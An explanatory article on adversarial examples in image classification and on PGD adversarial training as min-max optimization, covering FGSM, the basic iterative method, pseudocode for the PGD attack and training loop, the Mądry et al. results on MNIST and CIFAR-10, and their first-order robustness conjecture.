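# Adversarial training as min-max optimization with projected gradient descent

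## What is an adversarial example, and how were classifiers defended before 2017?

Adversarial training makes a machine-learning model harder to attack by attacking it throughout training and having it learn from the resulting inputs. The method developed in image recognition after researchers noticed in 2013 that a change too small to see can make a very accurate image classifier give a wrong answer. In June 2017, five researchers at MIT (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues) described the training in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* as a contest between an attacker, who picks the most damaging small change to each image, and a trainer, who picks the network that performs best despite those changes. To find the damaging changes, they used projected gradient descent (PGD), an algorithm that alters an image in many small steps to increase the network's error while keeping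 the total change within a set limit. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better than PGD, and they argued that a network needs to be considerably larger to withstand such attacks than to classify ordinary images. Most of the components of their method existed before 2017.

### Classifiers, losses and gradients

An image classifier takes in the pixel values of an image and returns one score for each class, such as "cat" or "truck". Its answer is the class with the highest score. In a neural network, these raw scores are called logits. The network computes them through a long chain of simple operations with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, called weights and usually written together as θ. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

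A classifier's error is usually measured by the cross-entropy loss, which for one labelled image is minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the true class. The loss is about 0.1 if that probability is 90%, and about 4.6 if it is 1%. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss over the training images. It uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which lists how fast the loss rises as each weight increases. Stochastic gradient descent computes this gradient for a handful of images, moves every weight a short way in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats with the next handful.

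Backpropagation can also compute how the loss changes with each pixel while the weights are held fixed. This gradient has one entry per pixel value, and an attacker can use it to decide which pixels to brighten and which to darken to make the network more wrong. Ordinary training doesn't prevent this because it lowers the average loss on images from the same source as the training set, and attackers can use other images.

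### Small changes, and how to measure them

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, discovered adversarial examples and named them. They took an image that a network classified correctly, picked a wrong label, and used L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimizer, to search for a tiny change that would produce that label while keeping every pixel in its legal range. The search succeeded reliably. In one well-known set of pictures, the network labels slightly altered photographs "ostrich", though none of them shows an ostrich. Random noise did far less harm, even when it was much larger than the adversarial change, so the direction of the change matters more than its size. Many of the altered images also transferred, meaning that other networks misclassified them too, including networks with a different design or different training data.

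An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model misclassifies it. The perturbation, written δ, is the list of changes to the individual pixel values. Defining "slightly" precisely requires a way to measure the size of δ, and there are several.

- The ℓ∞ size of δ is the largest change to any single value.
- The ℓ2 size is the ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
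- The ℓ1 size is the sum of the absolute changes.

The ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 sizes of a perturbation can differ greatly. If every pixel in a 28 by 28 image (784 pixels) changes by 0.1, the ℓ∞ size is 0.1, the ℓ2 size is 2.8 and the ℓ1 size is 78.4. If one pixel changes by 1 and the rest stay the same, all three sizes are 1. A limit on the ℓ∞ size therefore allows a faint change everywhere, while a limit on the ℓ1 size allows an obvious change in a few places. To study robustness, researchers must choose a perturbation set S, the changes that the attacker may make. They usually choose the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε, which contains all perturbations that change no pixel value by more than ε. This ball doesn't include every change that a human would fail to notice, but it is easy to compute with, which is a major advantage.

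Most of the early results come from two small image datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10. MNIST contains greyscale handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels. Its images are nearly black and white, so a person can still read a digit after each pixel changes by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, which are much harder to classify. Experimenters allow much smaller changes on CIFAR-10, typically 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

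Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the network's design and weights and can compute any gradient. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks this access and may, for example, build adversarial examples against a different network and hope that they transfer. White-box attacks are the harder test. A defence that works only while the network's weights are secret may fail once someone trains a good enough copy of the network.

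### One step, then many

The L-BFGS search was too slow to run on every image at every stage of training. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced a much faster attack, based on a new explanation of why adversarial examples exist. The paper attributed them to the linearity of deep networks, whereas earlier guesses had blamed extreme nonlinearity. Suppose a model multiplies each of n pixels by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who may change each pixel by ε can raise every pixel with a positive weight and lower every pixel with a negative one. If the weights have average magnitude m, the total moves by εmn. The change per pixel stays at ε, too small to see, however large the image is, but the effect on the total grows with the number of pixels.

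Networks are not linear, but their designers build them from nearly linear parts because such parts are easier to train. So one can treat the loss as linear in the neighbourhood of the image and solve the attacker's problem for that approximation. The solution is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here x is the image, y its true label, L the loss and ∇ₓL the gradient with respect to the pixels. The attack changes every pixel by exactly ε, up or down according to the sign of its gradient entry, and requires one gradient computation. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, a maxout network misclassified 89.4% of the resulting images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

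Because FGSM takes so little computation, it made training on adversarial examples practical. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the loss on the clean image and the loss on its FGSM version, which they recomputed with the current weights throughout training. The error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size barely helped (86.2% or 90.4% error, depending on the kind of noise), as expected under the linear account, since random increases and decreases mostly cancel. They noted in passing that their procedure could be seen as minimizing the worst-case error under attack. For a deep network, that is true only if FGSM finds the worst case, and the 17.9% error rate was measured only against FGSM.

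An attacker can get closer to the worst case by taking more than one step. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio moved each pixel by only 1 (out of 255) along the sign of the gradient, clipped the result so that no pixel was more than ε from its original value, and repeated this with the gradient recomputed at the new image. They took ten steps for ε = 8 and twenty for ε = 16. They called this the basic iterative method, and it differs from PGD only in its name and starting point. In the experiment that gave the paper its title, they printed adversarial images on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone, and found that a classifier still got a large fraction of them wrong.

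Later that year, the same three researchers tried adversarial training on ImageNet, a collection of photographs far larger and more varied than CIFAR-10, in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016). They trained a network with a one-step attack similar to FGSM, which protected it against that attack but gave little or no protection against two attacks that take many steps. Against the one-step attack at ε = 16, the trained network classified 73.9% of images correctly, compared with 29.5% for an ordinary network. Against an iterated attack that steers each image toward the least likely class, its accuracy was 1.5%, compared with 0.7% for the ordinary network. Against the basic iterative method, it was slightly less accurate than the ordinary network, at 23.2% compared with 25.9%.

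Kurakin and colleagues tried training on realistic images altered by an iterated attack, the strongest attack available as of late 2016. The training took a lot of computation, reduced accuracy on clean images, and produced no robustness that they could find. They suggested that much larger models might be necessary.

### Planning for the worst case

Statisticians had long had a way to think about opponents. In papers from 1939 on, Abraham Wald treated statistics as choosing a decision rule without knowing the true state of the world. Each rule has a risk, or expected loss, that depends on that state. One of Wald's answers was to pick the rule whose largest possible risk is smallest, as the title of Wald (1945), *Statistical decision functions which minimize the maximum risk*, describes. A biography on a University of St Andrews site traces the principle to Wald's first paper on decisions,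 and adds that scholars disagree about how much it owed to John von Neumann's 1928 paper on game theory. *The Mighty Maximin and worst-case analysis*, a website on Wald's model, presents the model as a game in which the decision maker tries to keep a cost low and a hostile Nature tries to raise it.

Robust optimization applied this idea to engineering and planning. Its standard textbook is *Robust Optimization* (2009), by Aharon Ben-Tal, Laurent El Ghaoui and Arkadi Nemirovski. A plan optimized for measured data may turn out to be terrible, or even impossible to carry out, if the measurements are a little off. The remedy is to first specify an uncertainty set, the range of values that the data might really have, and then choose the plan that does best under the worst values in it. The method assigns no probabilities to the values in the set.

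For some models, the worst case has a simple formula. Fitting a line by least squares while an opponent changes the table of inputs by a total size of up to γ is equivalent to fitting it normally with an added penalty of γ times the length of the coefficient vector. In logistic regression, which is a classifier without hidden layers, the worst ℓ∞ attack with budget ε lowers the score of the correct answer by exactly ε times the ℓ1 norm of the weights, and FGSM finds that attack. Deep networks have no such formula, which is why the attacker's half of the problem is difficult.

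In November 2015 two groups independently carried the worst-case objective over to neural networks. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Learning with a Strong Adversary*, proposed to choose the network g that minimizes

$$\sum_i \max_{\|r_i\| \le c} \ell\big(g(x_i + r_i),\, y_i\big)$$

where each image xᵢ gets its own perturbation rᵢ of size at most c, and ℓ is the loss. Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015), in *Understanding Adversarial Training*, wrote down essentially the same expression, took the term "uncertainty set" from robust optimization, and showed that the training examples of Goodfellow and colleagues drop out as a special case. So the min-max problem was in print, for deep networks, a year and a half before the MIT paper. Huang and colleagues even had a proposition on how to train with it: under mild conditions, the gradient of the worst-case loss is the ordinary gradient taken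 at the worst-case image.

Both groups only approximated the image that maximizes the loss. Shaham and colleagues considered the exact maximization intractable in general and a full search at every update impractical, so they replaced the loss with its linear approximation and took a single step. They mentioned projected gradient descent in one sentence, as a way to solve the approximate problem. Huang and colleagues also linearized the loss. Their step is exactly FGSM under an ℓ∞ limit, but they trained with an ℓ2 limit, where the step follows the gradient itself.

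Huang and colleagues ran the same kind of test. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of ℓ2 size 0.5, their strongest attack cut an ordinary network's accuracy to 41.0%, and their training raised this to 75.0%. But an ordinary network with batch normalization, a common device for stabilizing training that was not intended as a defence, scored 73.8% under the same attack. When both networks used batch normalization, adversarial training raised accuracy by about two percentage points. The undefended network probably scored so well more because the one-step attack was weak than because the network was robust.

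Shaham and colleagues tested their networks on a fixed set of images made to fool a different, ordinary network, and then on fresh FGSM examples. Mądry and colleagues later pointed out that one of the reported results, 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7, cannot be right as a measure of robustness. With pixels between 0 and 1, an attacker who may change each one by 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey rectangle, and no classifier can label 70% of those rectangles correctly. FGSM had failed to find this attack, even though it is simple enough to write down by hand.

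The MIT group's contribution was mostly to the attack. They treated the inner problem as solvable, ran PGD on it from many random starting points, and found that the runs ended at similar loss values, so they thought a better gradient attack was unlikely to exist. They then trained on the PGD examples alone, whereas Kurakin and colleagues had mixed iterated examples with clean ones, and the training worked. This showed that training against iterated attacks was possible in principle, though it did not exactly refute the 2016 result, because MNIST and CIFAR-10 are much easier than ImageNet. They tested the networks with white-box and black-box attacks at least as strong as the ones used in training. The lowest robust accuracy they measured (the share of test images still classified correctly under attack) was 89.3% on MNIST at ε = 0.3 and 45.8% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8 out of 255. They published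 the code and invited other researchers to break both networks.

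## What is the min-max problem, and how does PGD adversarial training attack it?

Ordinary training searches for weights with a low average loss on unaltered images. The min-max problem adds an attacker to that average, and Mądry and colleagues wrote it as follows:

$$\min_\theta \rho(\theta), \qquad \text{where} \quad \rho(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

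The innermost term of the formula, L(θ, x+δ, y), is the loss of a network with weights θ on an image x with true label y, after an attacker has added a perturbation δ from the perturbation set S. The label stays the same because S is supposed to contain only changes too small to alter what the image shows. The inner maximization is the search for the highest loss that any δ in S can cause on this image.

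D is the probability distribution that labelled images come from, and 𝔼 is the average over it. That average, ρ(θ), is the worst-case loss of the weights θ. In the outer minimization, the trainer searches for the θ that makes ρ(θ) as small as possible. The trainer can't average over D itself, so in practice they average over the training set.

The maximum sits inside the minimum, so the attacker moves second and can tailor the attack to the network's weights, as Zico Kolter and Aleksander Mądry explain in *From adversarial examples to training robust models*, a chapter of their online tutorial. If the order were reversed, the attacker would have to commit to one altered copy of each image before training began, and the trainer would only have to fit a network to those copies. That would be much easier, but an attacker could then look for new adversarial examples against the finished network.

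If a network misclassifies an image, it gives some wrong class at least as high a probability as the true one. The true class then has a probability of at most one half, so the cross-entropy loss is at least −ln(0.5), or about 0.69. An image whose worst-case loss is below 0.69 therefore has no adversarial example anywhere in S, whatever method the attacker uses. The average worst-case loss, ρ(θ), also limits how many images attackers can flip. Each image they can flip adds at least 0.69 to the total, so if ρ(θ) is 0.07, they can flip at most about one image in ten.

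Whether any network can reach such a small value depends on S. Against the grey-rectangle attack (ε = 0.5 on MNIST), no network can get the worst-case loss below about 2.3 (ln 10), the loss from assigning equal probability to all ten digits, which are about equally common.

### Attacks and defences in one formula

The network's weights are already fixed when an attacker chooses δ, so every attack that stays inside S is an attempt at the inner maximization. FGSM solves a linear approximation of this problem, and the basic iterative method makes a new linear approximation after every small step. Random noise chooses δ without using the loss, and a transferred attack solves the inner problem for a different network's weights. Attacks on the same network and image can therefore be compared by the loss they reach, with a higher loss meaning a better attack.

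Most defences that change training attempt the outer minimization, and they differ mainly in how they handle the maximum inside it. Ordinary training is the case where S contains only δ = 0. Training on randomly shifted or flipped images, a standard practice in image recognition, replaces the maximum with an average over random changes, as *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018) points out. FGSM training uses the maximum of a linear approximation of the loss. Training on the results of several different attacks approximates the true maximum better because the search covers more of S.

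Some defences proposed at the time didn't fit the min-max formula, such as detectors meant to recognize and reject adversarial examples, and methods that simplify each image before classifying it. Mądry and colleagues complained that it was unclear what these defences guaranteed, since nobody could be certain that a given attack had found the most damaging example. The min-max formula at least defines the goal, which is to minimize the loss on the most damaging examples.

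The min-max formulation doesn't specify how to find the maximum loss over S. Any attack that stays inside S gives a lower bound on that loss, but the guarantee above holds only for the true maximum. Kolter and Mądry's tutorial lists two alternatives. An exact solver finds the true maximum, but it has to solve an integer program (an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers) with about one variable per hidden unit, which is impractical for every image on every pass through the training set. A convex relaxation replaces the problem with an easier one whose answer is never lower than the true maximum. Training on that upper bound produces networks with provable robustness, but the tutorial reports that training on the lower bound, as PGD adversarial training does, gives better accuracy in practice, both on clean images and under the best known attacks.

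### A linear model, where one step is enough

For a linear classifier, the inner problem can be solved in one line of arithmetic. For example, a model might have two inputs, weights w = (2, −1), no constant term, and labels +1 and −1. The sign of its score, w·x, gives the predicted label. The input x = (1, 1) has a score of 2 − 1 = 1. If the true label is +1, the margin (the score times the label) is also 1. The logistic loss, which is the cross-entropy loss for two classes, is ln(1 + e^(−margin)), or about 0.313 here.

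Now suppose an attacker may change each input by up to ε = 0.2. The first weight is positive, so the attacker lowers the first input, which lowers the score by 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. The second weight is negative, so the attacker raises the second input, which lowers the score by another 0.2. The altered input is (0.8, 1.2), and its score is 1.6 − 1.2 = 0.4. The score has fallen by 0.2 × (2 + 1) = 0.6, which is ε times the ℓ1 norm of the weights. The loss rises from 0.313 to 0.513.

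This is the true maximum, because the loss depends on the input only through the margin and always rises as the margin falls, and no other allowed change lowers the margin by more than 0.6. FGSM finds it in one step because the gradient of the loss with respect to x is a negative number times w, so its signs are (−, +) at every point. Recomputing the gradient along the way would not change the direction of the step. The prediction does not flip here, since the margin is still positive. Flipping it would require an ε above 1/3.

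The damage is modest with two inputs, but an image has hundreds of inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression to tell threes from sevens on MNIST, and it misclassified 1.6% of clean images. FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised the error rate to 99%. One step finds the worst perturbation exactly for this model, so 99% is the true worst-case error, whereas the same attack on a deep network gives only a lower bound on the worst-case error.

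The trainer's half is also simple here. Instead of minimizing ln(1 + e^(−margin)), the trainer minimizes

$$\ln\big(1 + e^{\,\varepsilon\|w\|_1 - y\,(w\cdot x)}\big)$$

This resembles ℓ1 regularization, which reduces overfitting by adding a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the loss, except that here the term sits inside the logarithm. Once the model classifies an image by a wide margin, the loss is nearly flat and the term hardly matters, whereas an ordinary ℓ1 penalty keeps pushing the weights down. Goodfellow and colleagues saw the difference when they tried both on a deep network. Adversarial training with ε = 0.25 gave good results, but an ℓ1 penalty on the first layer with a coefficient of only 0.0025 was already too strong, and the network got stuck with an error of over 5% on the training set.

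### A curved loss, where one step can overshoot

In a deep network, the gradient changes as the image changes. Suppose an attacker controls a single pixel, with ε = 1, and changing it by δ changes the loss by δ − 2δ². At δ = 0 the slope is 1, so FGSM takes the full step to δ = 1. This changes the loss by 1 − 2 = −1, so the attack has made the network more confident in the right answer.

With steps of 0.1, the attacker can check the slope (1 − 4δ) after each step. The slope is 0.6 at δ = 0.1 and 0.2 at δ = 0.2, so the attacker keeps increasing δ. At δ = 0.3 the slope is −0.2, so the attacker steps back to 0.2, and δ then alternates between 0.2 and 0.3. The loss is 0.12 at both points, just below the maximum of 0.125 at δ = 0.25. Steps of 0.05 would reach that maximum exactly.

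The attacker must also stay inside the perturbation set. If ε were 0.15, the second step would end outside the set, at 0.2, so the attacker would move back to the nearest allowed value, 0.15. The slope there is still upward, so every later step would also end at 0.15. The loss there, 0.105, is the highest in this smaller set.

Real losses curve enough that FGSM's single step is much weaker than an attack with many small steps. On an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network with ε = 8 out of 255, FGSM left 32.7% of the test images correctly classified, while an attack with 20 small steps left 3.5%. Mądry and colleagues also plotted the loss along the straight line from several clean images to their adversarial versions. Close to the clean image, the loss sometimes rose faster toward the FGSM example, but near the edge of the perturbation set, the PGD example always had the higher loss.

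### The PGD attack, line by line

Projected gradient descent is a standard method for optimizing a function when the answer must lie in a given set. The word "descent" comes from minimization. An attacker wants to raise the loss, so the attack really climbs, and some authors call it projected gradient ascent. For the ℓ∞ ball, with K steps of size α, it works as follows:

```
PGD(θ, x, y):
    δ ← random values, each between −ε and ε
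    repeat K times:
        g ← gradient of L(θ, x + δ, y) with respect to the pixels
        δ ← δ + α · sign(g)
        δ ← clip every entry of δ to the range [−ε, ε]
        δ ← clip(x + δ, 0, 1) − x
    return x + δ
```

Different random starts can lead to different perturbed images, so an attacker can run the attack several times on the same image and keep the most damaging result. Random starts also help in training. Kolter and Mądry warn in their tutorial that if every attack starts at the clean image, a network can learn a loss that is shallow there but steep right next to it. An attack from that point gets a misleading gradient, so the network seems robust when it isn't.

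The gradient is the slope of the loss at the current altered image, so the attacker has to recompute it at every step. Taking the sign discards the size of each entry, so each pixel moves by α whether its gradient is large or tiny. This is the best small move under an ℓ∞ limit because the limit applies to each pixel separately. Changing one pixel a lot doesn't reduce how much the others can change, so the attacker has no reason to hold any of them back. Under an ℓ2 limit, the pixels share a single limit on their combined change, and the attacker follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length. Using the sign also makes α easier to choose, because the step is the same length however steep the loss is.

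Projection means moving to the nearest point in the allowed set. For the ℓ∞ ball, this means clipping the change to each pixel. If ε = 0.3, a change of 0.34 becomes 0.3, and a change of 0.2 is unchanged. The last line of the loop keeps the image valid. *MNIST Challenge* (2017), the code and contest that the MIT group published with their network, requires every pixel to lie between 0 and 1. This weakens the attacker a little, since a pixel already at 0 can only increase.

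For MNIST, the MIT group used ε = 0.3 and 40 steps of 0.01, on the scale from 0 to 1. For CIFAR-10, they used ε = 8 and seven steps of 2, on the scale from 0 to 255. In both cases the steps add up to more than ε (0.4 on MNIST and 14 on CIFAR-10), so an attack that started at the clean image could reach any edge of the ball. An attack from a random start may fall short, because on MNIST a pixel whose perturbation starts at −0.3 would need 60 steps to get to +0.3, and the attack takes only 40. The PGD function in Torchattacks, a library of attacks, still defaults to the 2017 CIFAR-10 values, except that it takes ten steps instead of seven.

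### The training loop and its cost

PGD adversarial training puts this attack inside stochastic gradient descent:

```
start with random weights θ
repeat until training ends:
    draw a small batch B of labelled images
    for each (x, y) in B:
        x_adv ← PGD(θ, x, y)
    g ← average over B of the gradient of L(θ, x_adv, y)
        with respect to the weights
    θ ← θ − η · g
```

Here η is the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move. Training alternates between changing the pixels in the attack and changing the weights in the update, holding the other fixed each time. The trainer discards the adversarial examples after one update because it computed them for the old weights. The update treats x_adv as an ordinary training image and ignores how the attack will change in response to the new weights. Optimization theory is needed to determine whether the update still lowers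 the worst-case loss.

In one iteration on the linear model, the attack changes the input from (1, 1) to (0.8, 1.2), and the update with η = 1 changes the weights from (2, −1) to about (2.32, −0.52). The margin on the clean input rises from 1 to 1.80. The ℓ1 norm of the weights falls from 3 to 2.84, so an attacker with the same ε can reduce the margin by at most 0.57 instead of 0.6. The worst-case loss drops from 0.513 to 0.255.

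An ordinary training step on the clean input, with the same learning rate, would give weights of about (2.27, −0.73). That also raises the margin, but the ℓ1 norm stays at 3, so the attacker can do as much damage as before, and the worst-case loss falls only to 0.330. Part of the gap between this and the adversarial step arises because harder examples produce larger gradients and therefore longer steps. The rest comes from the direction of the adversarial step, which shrank the second weight more than it increased the first because the attacker had raised the second input.

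Kolter and Mądry's tutorial runs the loop on a small MNIST network with a mild attack, ε = 0.1 and 20 steps of size 0.01. After ordinary training, the network got 1.1% of clean test images wrong and 71% of attacked ones. A new network of the same design got 17% of attacked images wrong after one pass through the training set with PGD adversarial training, and 2.8% after ten passes. Doubling the number of attack steps raised the error on attacked images only to 2.9%. The error on clean images also fell slightly, to 0.85%, which the tutorial calls a peculiarity of MNIST. According to the tutorial, many people mix in some of the ordinary loss, which tends to improve accuracy on clean images.

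The attack makes training require much more computation. A network computes its loss in a forward pass and the gradient in a backward pass, and the pair takes about as much computation whether the gradient is for pixels or for weights. Ordinary training needs one pair per image. PGD adversarial training with K attack steps needs K + 1 pairs, one for each step and one for the weight update, which comes to eight for the CIFAR-10 settings and 41 for the MNIST settings.

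Measured times are a little shorter than the formula predicts. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, reported 780 minutes for ordinary training of a wide network on CIFAR-10 and 5,418 minutes for training with seven PGD steps, 6.9 times as long. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes, two steps took 2.5 times as long as ordinary training and seven steps took 6.4 times as long, where the formula predicts 3 and 8. The attack steps probably take somewhat less time than the update because they don't need the gradients for the weights. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast Is Better Than Free*, list the original CIFAR-10 training at 4,966 minutes, or about three and a half days.

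Training for a few days on small images is inconvenient, but ImageNet requires much more computation. Shafahi and colleagues noted that two groups who had trained ImageNet networks against iterated attacks used 53 and 128 GPUs.

### What the first networks achieved

The MNIST network was small, with two convolutional layers (which apply the same small filters all over the image) and one large ordinary layer. For CIFAR-10, the MIT group used a residual network, a common deep design, with layers ten times their usual width. These are the shares of test images that the two networks classified correctly:

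| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8 of 255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| One PGD run with the training settings | 93.2% | 50.0% |
| Strongest PGD attack | 89.3% | 45.8% |
| Strongest attack transferred from a second PGD-trained copy | 95.7% | 64.2% |

After ordinary training, the same MNIST design reached 99.2% accuracy on clean images but only 6.4% under FGSM, the weakest white-box attack in the table. The CIFAR-10 design reached 95.2% on clean images but only 3.5% under 20 steps of PGD. So on CIFAR-10, PGD adversarial training raised robust accuracy by about 42 percentage points and lowered clean accuracy by about eight. On MNIST, it barely lowered clean accuracy.

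The strongest MNIST attack took 100 steps from each of 20 random starts, which is 2,000 gradients per image. Increasing only the steps from 40 to 100 lowered accuracy from 93.2% to 91.8%, and increasing only the starts from 1 to 20 lowered it to 90.4%. Doing both lowered it to 89.3%. For about 4% of the test images, a single run of the training attack therefore missed adversarial examples that the same method found with more steps and starts.

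The group also ran PGD on a loss from an attack by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner. This loss compares class scores directly instead of using probabilities. Accuracy under this attack was 94.0% on MNIST and 46.8% on CIFAR-10, slightly higher than under a comparable run on the cross-entropy loss.

The strongest attack on CIFAR-10 used much less computation, with only 20 steps. Mądry and colleagues said that other settings didn't lower accuracy significantly, and later tests support this. When Shafahi and colleagues attacked the published network, its accuracy was 45.8% with 20 steps, 45.3% with 100 steps, and 45.5% with ten restarts of the 20-step attack. Mądry and colleagues described the CIFAR-10 result as "still far from satisfactory".

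MNIST may be easier partly because it allows a shortcut. The first layer of the group's robust network used only three of its 32 filters, each with a single nonzero weight. Such a filter compares each pixel with a threshold and outputs zero below it, which erases small changes to dark pixels. This suits MNIST digits better than colour photographs because the digits are nearly black and white, so a change of 0.3 can't move a pixel past the middle of the brightness range.

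The network learned the thresholds through training. When the researchers built the same features into a network by hand but did not train it adversarially, PGD fooled it on every test image.

Transferred attacks did less damage to the PGD-trained network, as expected, because they solve the inner problem for a different network's weights. Examples made on an ordinarily trained copy of the CIFAR-10 network left it at 86.0% accuracy, barely below its accuracy on clean images. The same kind of attack reduced another ordinary network to 0.0%, so keeping that network's weights secret would not have protected it. Lowering the PGD-trained network's accuracy to 64.2% required examples made on a second PGD-trained network, which the attacker would first have to spend days training.

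## Why was PGD thought to be the strongest attack that uses gradients?

PGD has to come close to the highest loss in the perturbation set for a low loss on PGD examples to mean that a network is robust. In 2017 there was little reason to expect that it would, because the loss of a deep network can have many local maxima, which are perturbations that no small allowed change can make more damaging. PGD climbs to one of them and stays there, even if a much higher one lies elsewhere in the set. The MIT group ran PGD many times on the same images to see how much the maxima it found differed.

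### Losses from many starting points

Mądry and colleagues picked a test image, started PGD from 20 random points in the ℓ∞ ball around it, and recorded the loss over 100 steps. They did this on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with an ordinary network and a PGD-trained network for each dataset. In all four cases the loss rose quickly and then levelled off, and the 20 runs ended at similar values, especially on CIFAR-10.

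The losses levelled off much lower on the PGD-trained networks than on the ordinary ones. On the ordinary networks they reached the tens or higher, so the network gave the true class almost no probability. On the PGD-trained networks they stayed at around 5 or less for the MNIST image and below 0.4 for the CIFAR-10 image. A loss below 0.69 rules out a misclassification, so all 20 attacks on that CIFAR-10 image failed.

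Twenty runs could easily miss a rare, much higher maximum, so the researchers ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of five images from each dataset. They continued every run until the loss stopped rising, then plotted histograms of the final losses with a logarithmic frequency scale, which makes rare results easier to see. The losses were tightly clustered for each image and network, and they reported no outliers.

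### Separate maxima of similar height

The clustering would be unremarkable if every run ended at the same perturbation, so the researchers measured the straight-line distance and the angle between every pair of maxima. The distances were close to those expected between two random points in the ball. On MNIST with ε = 0.3, the expected distance is about 6.9, compared with 16.8 between opposite corners. The angles were close to 90°, which is normal for unrelated directions in so many dimensions. Two random perturbations of a 784-pixel image typically form an angle within about two degrees of 90°.

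Madry et al. also measured the loss along the straight line between two maxima. It was highest at the two ends and lower in the middle by a constant factor, so the maxima were separate peaks rather than points on one plateau. But the loss along the whole line was considerably higher than at a random point in the ball.

This variety suggested that a recent theory of adversarial examples was incomplete. Florian Tramèr and colleagues had estimated that only about 50 independent directions around an image were adversarial. Some of the perturbations that PGD found had a negative inner product with the gradient at the clean image, so they pointed partly against the direction in which the loss initially rises fastest. The perturbations also aligned less with that gradient as the allowed size grew. FGSM uses only the gradient at the clean image, so it can't find perturbations like these.

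### The conjecture

Based on these experiments, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients of the loss with respect to the input "will not find significantly better local maxima than PGD", though they didn't define "significantly". If they were right, a network that is robust to PGD would be robust to every first-order attack, and they thought these included all the approaches in use at the time. They expected even stronger protection against attackers who can't compute gradients. Such attackers can still estimate a gradient by comparing the network's outputs on slightly different inputs, but they have less information.

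The MIT group compared its proposal to the way cryptographers define security. Anyone can break most ciphers by trying every key, so cryptographers require only that no attacker can do it in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the key length. Similarly, a network could count as secure even if adversarial examples exist, as long as realistic attackers can't find them. The group limited the attacker's information instead of the computing time because researchers didn't yet understand how hard many machine-learning problems are to compute. Nearly all optimization in machine learning relied on gradients anyway.

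A limit on computing time applies to every method, including those not yet invented, whereas a limit to gradients leaves out attackers who use something else. Real attackers are free to use other tools, such as an integer-program solver. The conjecture also needs some limit on computation to make sense, because with unlimited time a first-order attacker could evaluate the loss on a fine grid over the whole ball and get as close to the true maximum as they liked.

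The group acknowledged that their experiments could not rule out isolated maxima with a much higher loss. They argued that first-order methods would have trouble finding such maxima, since so many random starts had failed to. In *Adversarial Robustness via Optimization Lens*, the slides for a talk, Mądry suggested that the maxima the group had found were close to the global ones. But he added the "key caveat" that the group had checked its attacks only from the first-order perspective, and that much better attacks might exist.

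In their 2018 conference paper, Mądry and colleagues wrote that their tests of the trained networks had validated the hypothesis. In the 2019 revision, they wrote only that those tests gave more evidence for it.

### Three claims about PGD

The experiments and the conjecture can be taken to support three different claims:

- PGD finds nearly the highest loss in the perturbation set.
- PGD finds an adversarial example for nearly every image that has one.
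- A network trained against PGD withstands all attacks that use only gradients.

PGD can get very close to the highest loss and still miss a misclassification. Suppose it reaches a loss of 0.67 on some image, where the true maximum is 0.72. At the point PGD found, the network still gives the true class a probability of 51%, so it classifies the image correctly. At the true maximum the probability is 49%, and if nearly all of the rest goes to a single wrong class, the network misclassifies the image. On an ordinary network, PGD might reach a loss of only 40 where 100 is possible, but the network misclassifies the image at either loss.

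The group's MNIST results are evidence against the claim that a single PGD run finds nearly all misclassifications. One run of 100 steps missed nearly a quarter of the errors that 20 such runs found, even though the final losses looked similar in the histograms.

The claim about protection is weaker in one respect, because it can be true even if PGD falls far short of the highest loss, as long as all other gradient attacks do too. Testing it requires a variety of gradient attacks, but the ones in the 2017 paper were closely related. For example, the researchers used PGD to maximize Carlini and Wagner's loss. They also tried a targeted attack, which pushes the image toward a chosen wrong class. With 40 steps and one start, the targeted attack reduced the MNIST network's accuracy to 92.7%, slightly lower than the 93.2% under ordinary PGD with the same number of steps.

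### How much 100,000 starts can rule out

Suppose each random start on an image has a probability p of reaching an unusually high maximum. The probability that none of 100,000 starts reaches one is (1 − p)^100,000, which falls below 5% once p exceeds about 3 in 100,000. So p is very probably below that for the images in the experiment. An attacker who ran PGD another 1,000 times on one of them would then have at most about a 3% chance of finding such a maximum.

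This is good evidence that more random restarts won't help much in finding a far higher loss, but poor evidence that no higher maximum exists, because the ball has far too many dimensions for 100,000 points to cover it. For example, PGD might reach a high maximum only from starts within a box that spans 98% of the allowed range of every pixel. A random start would have to land inside the box for all 784 pixels at once, and the probability of that is 0.98^784, or about one in 7.6 million.

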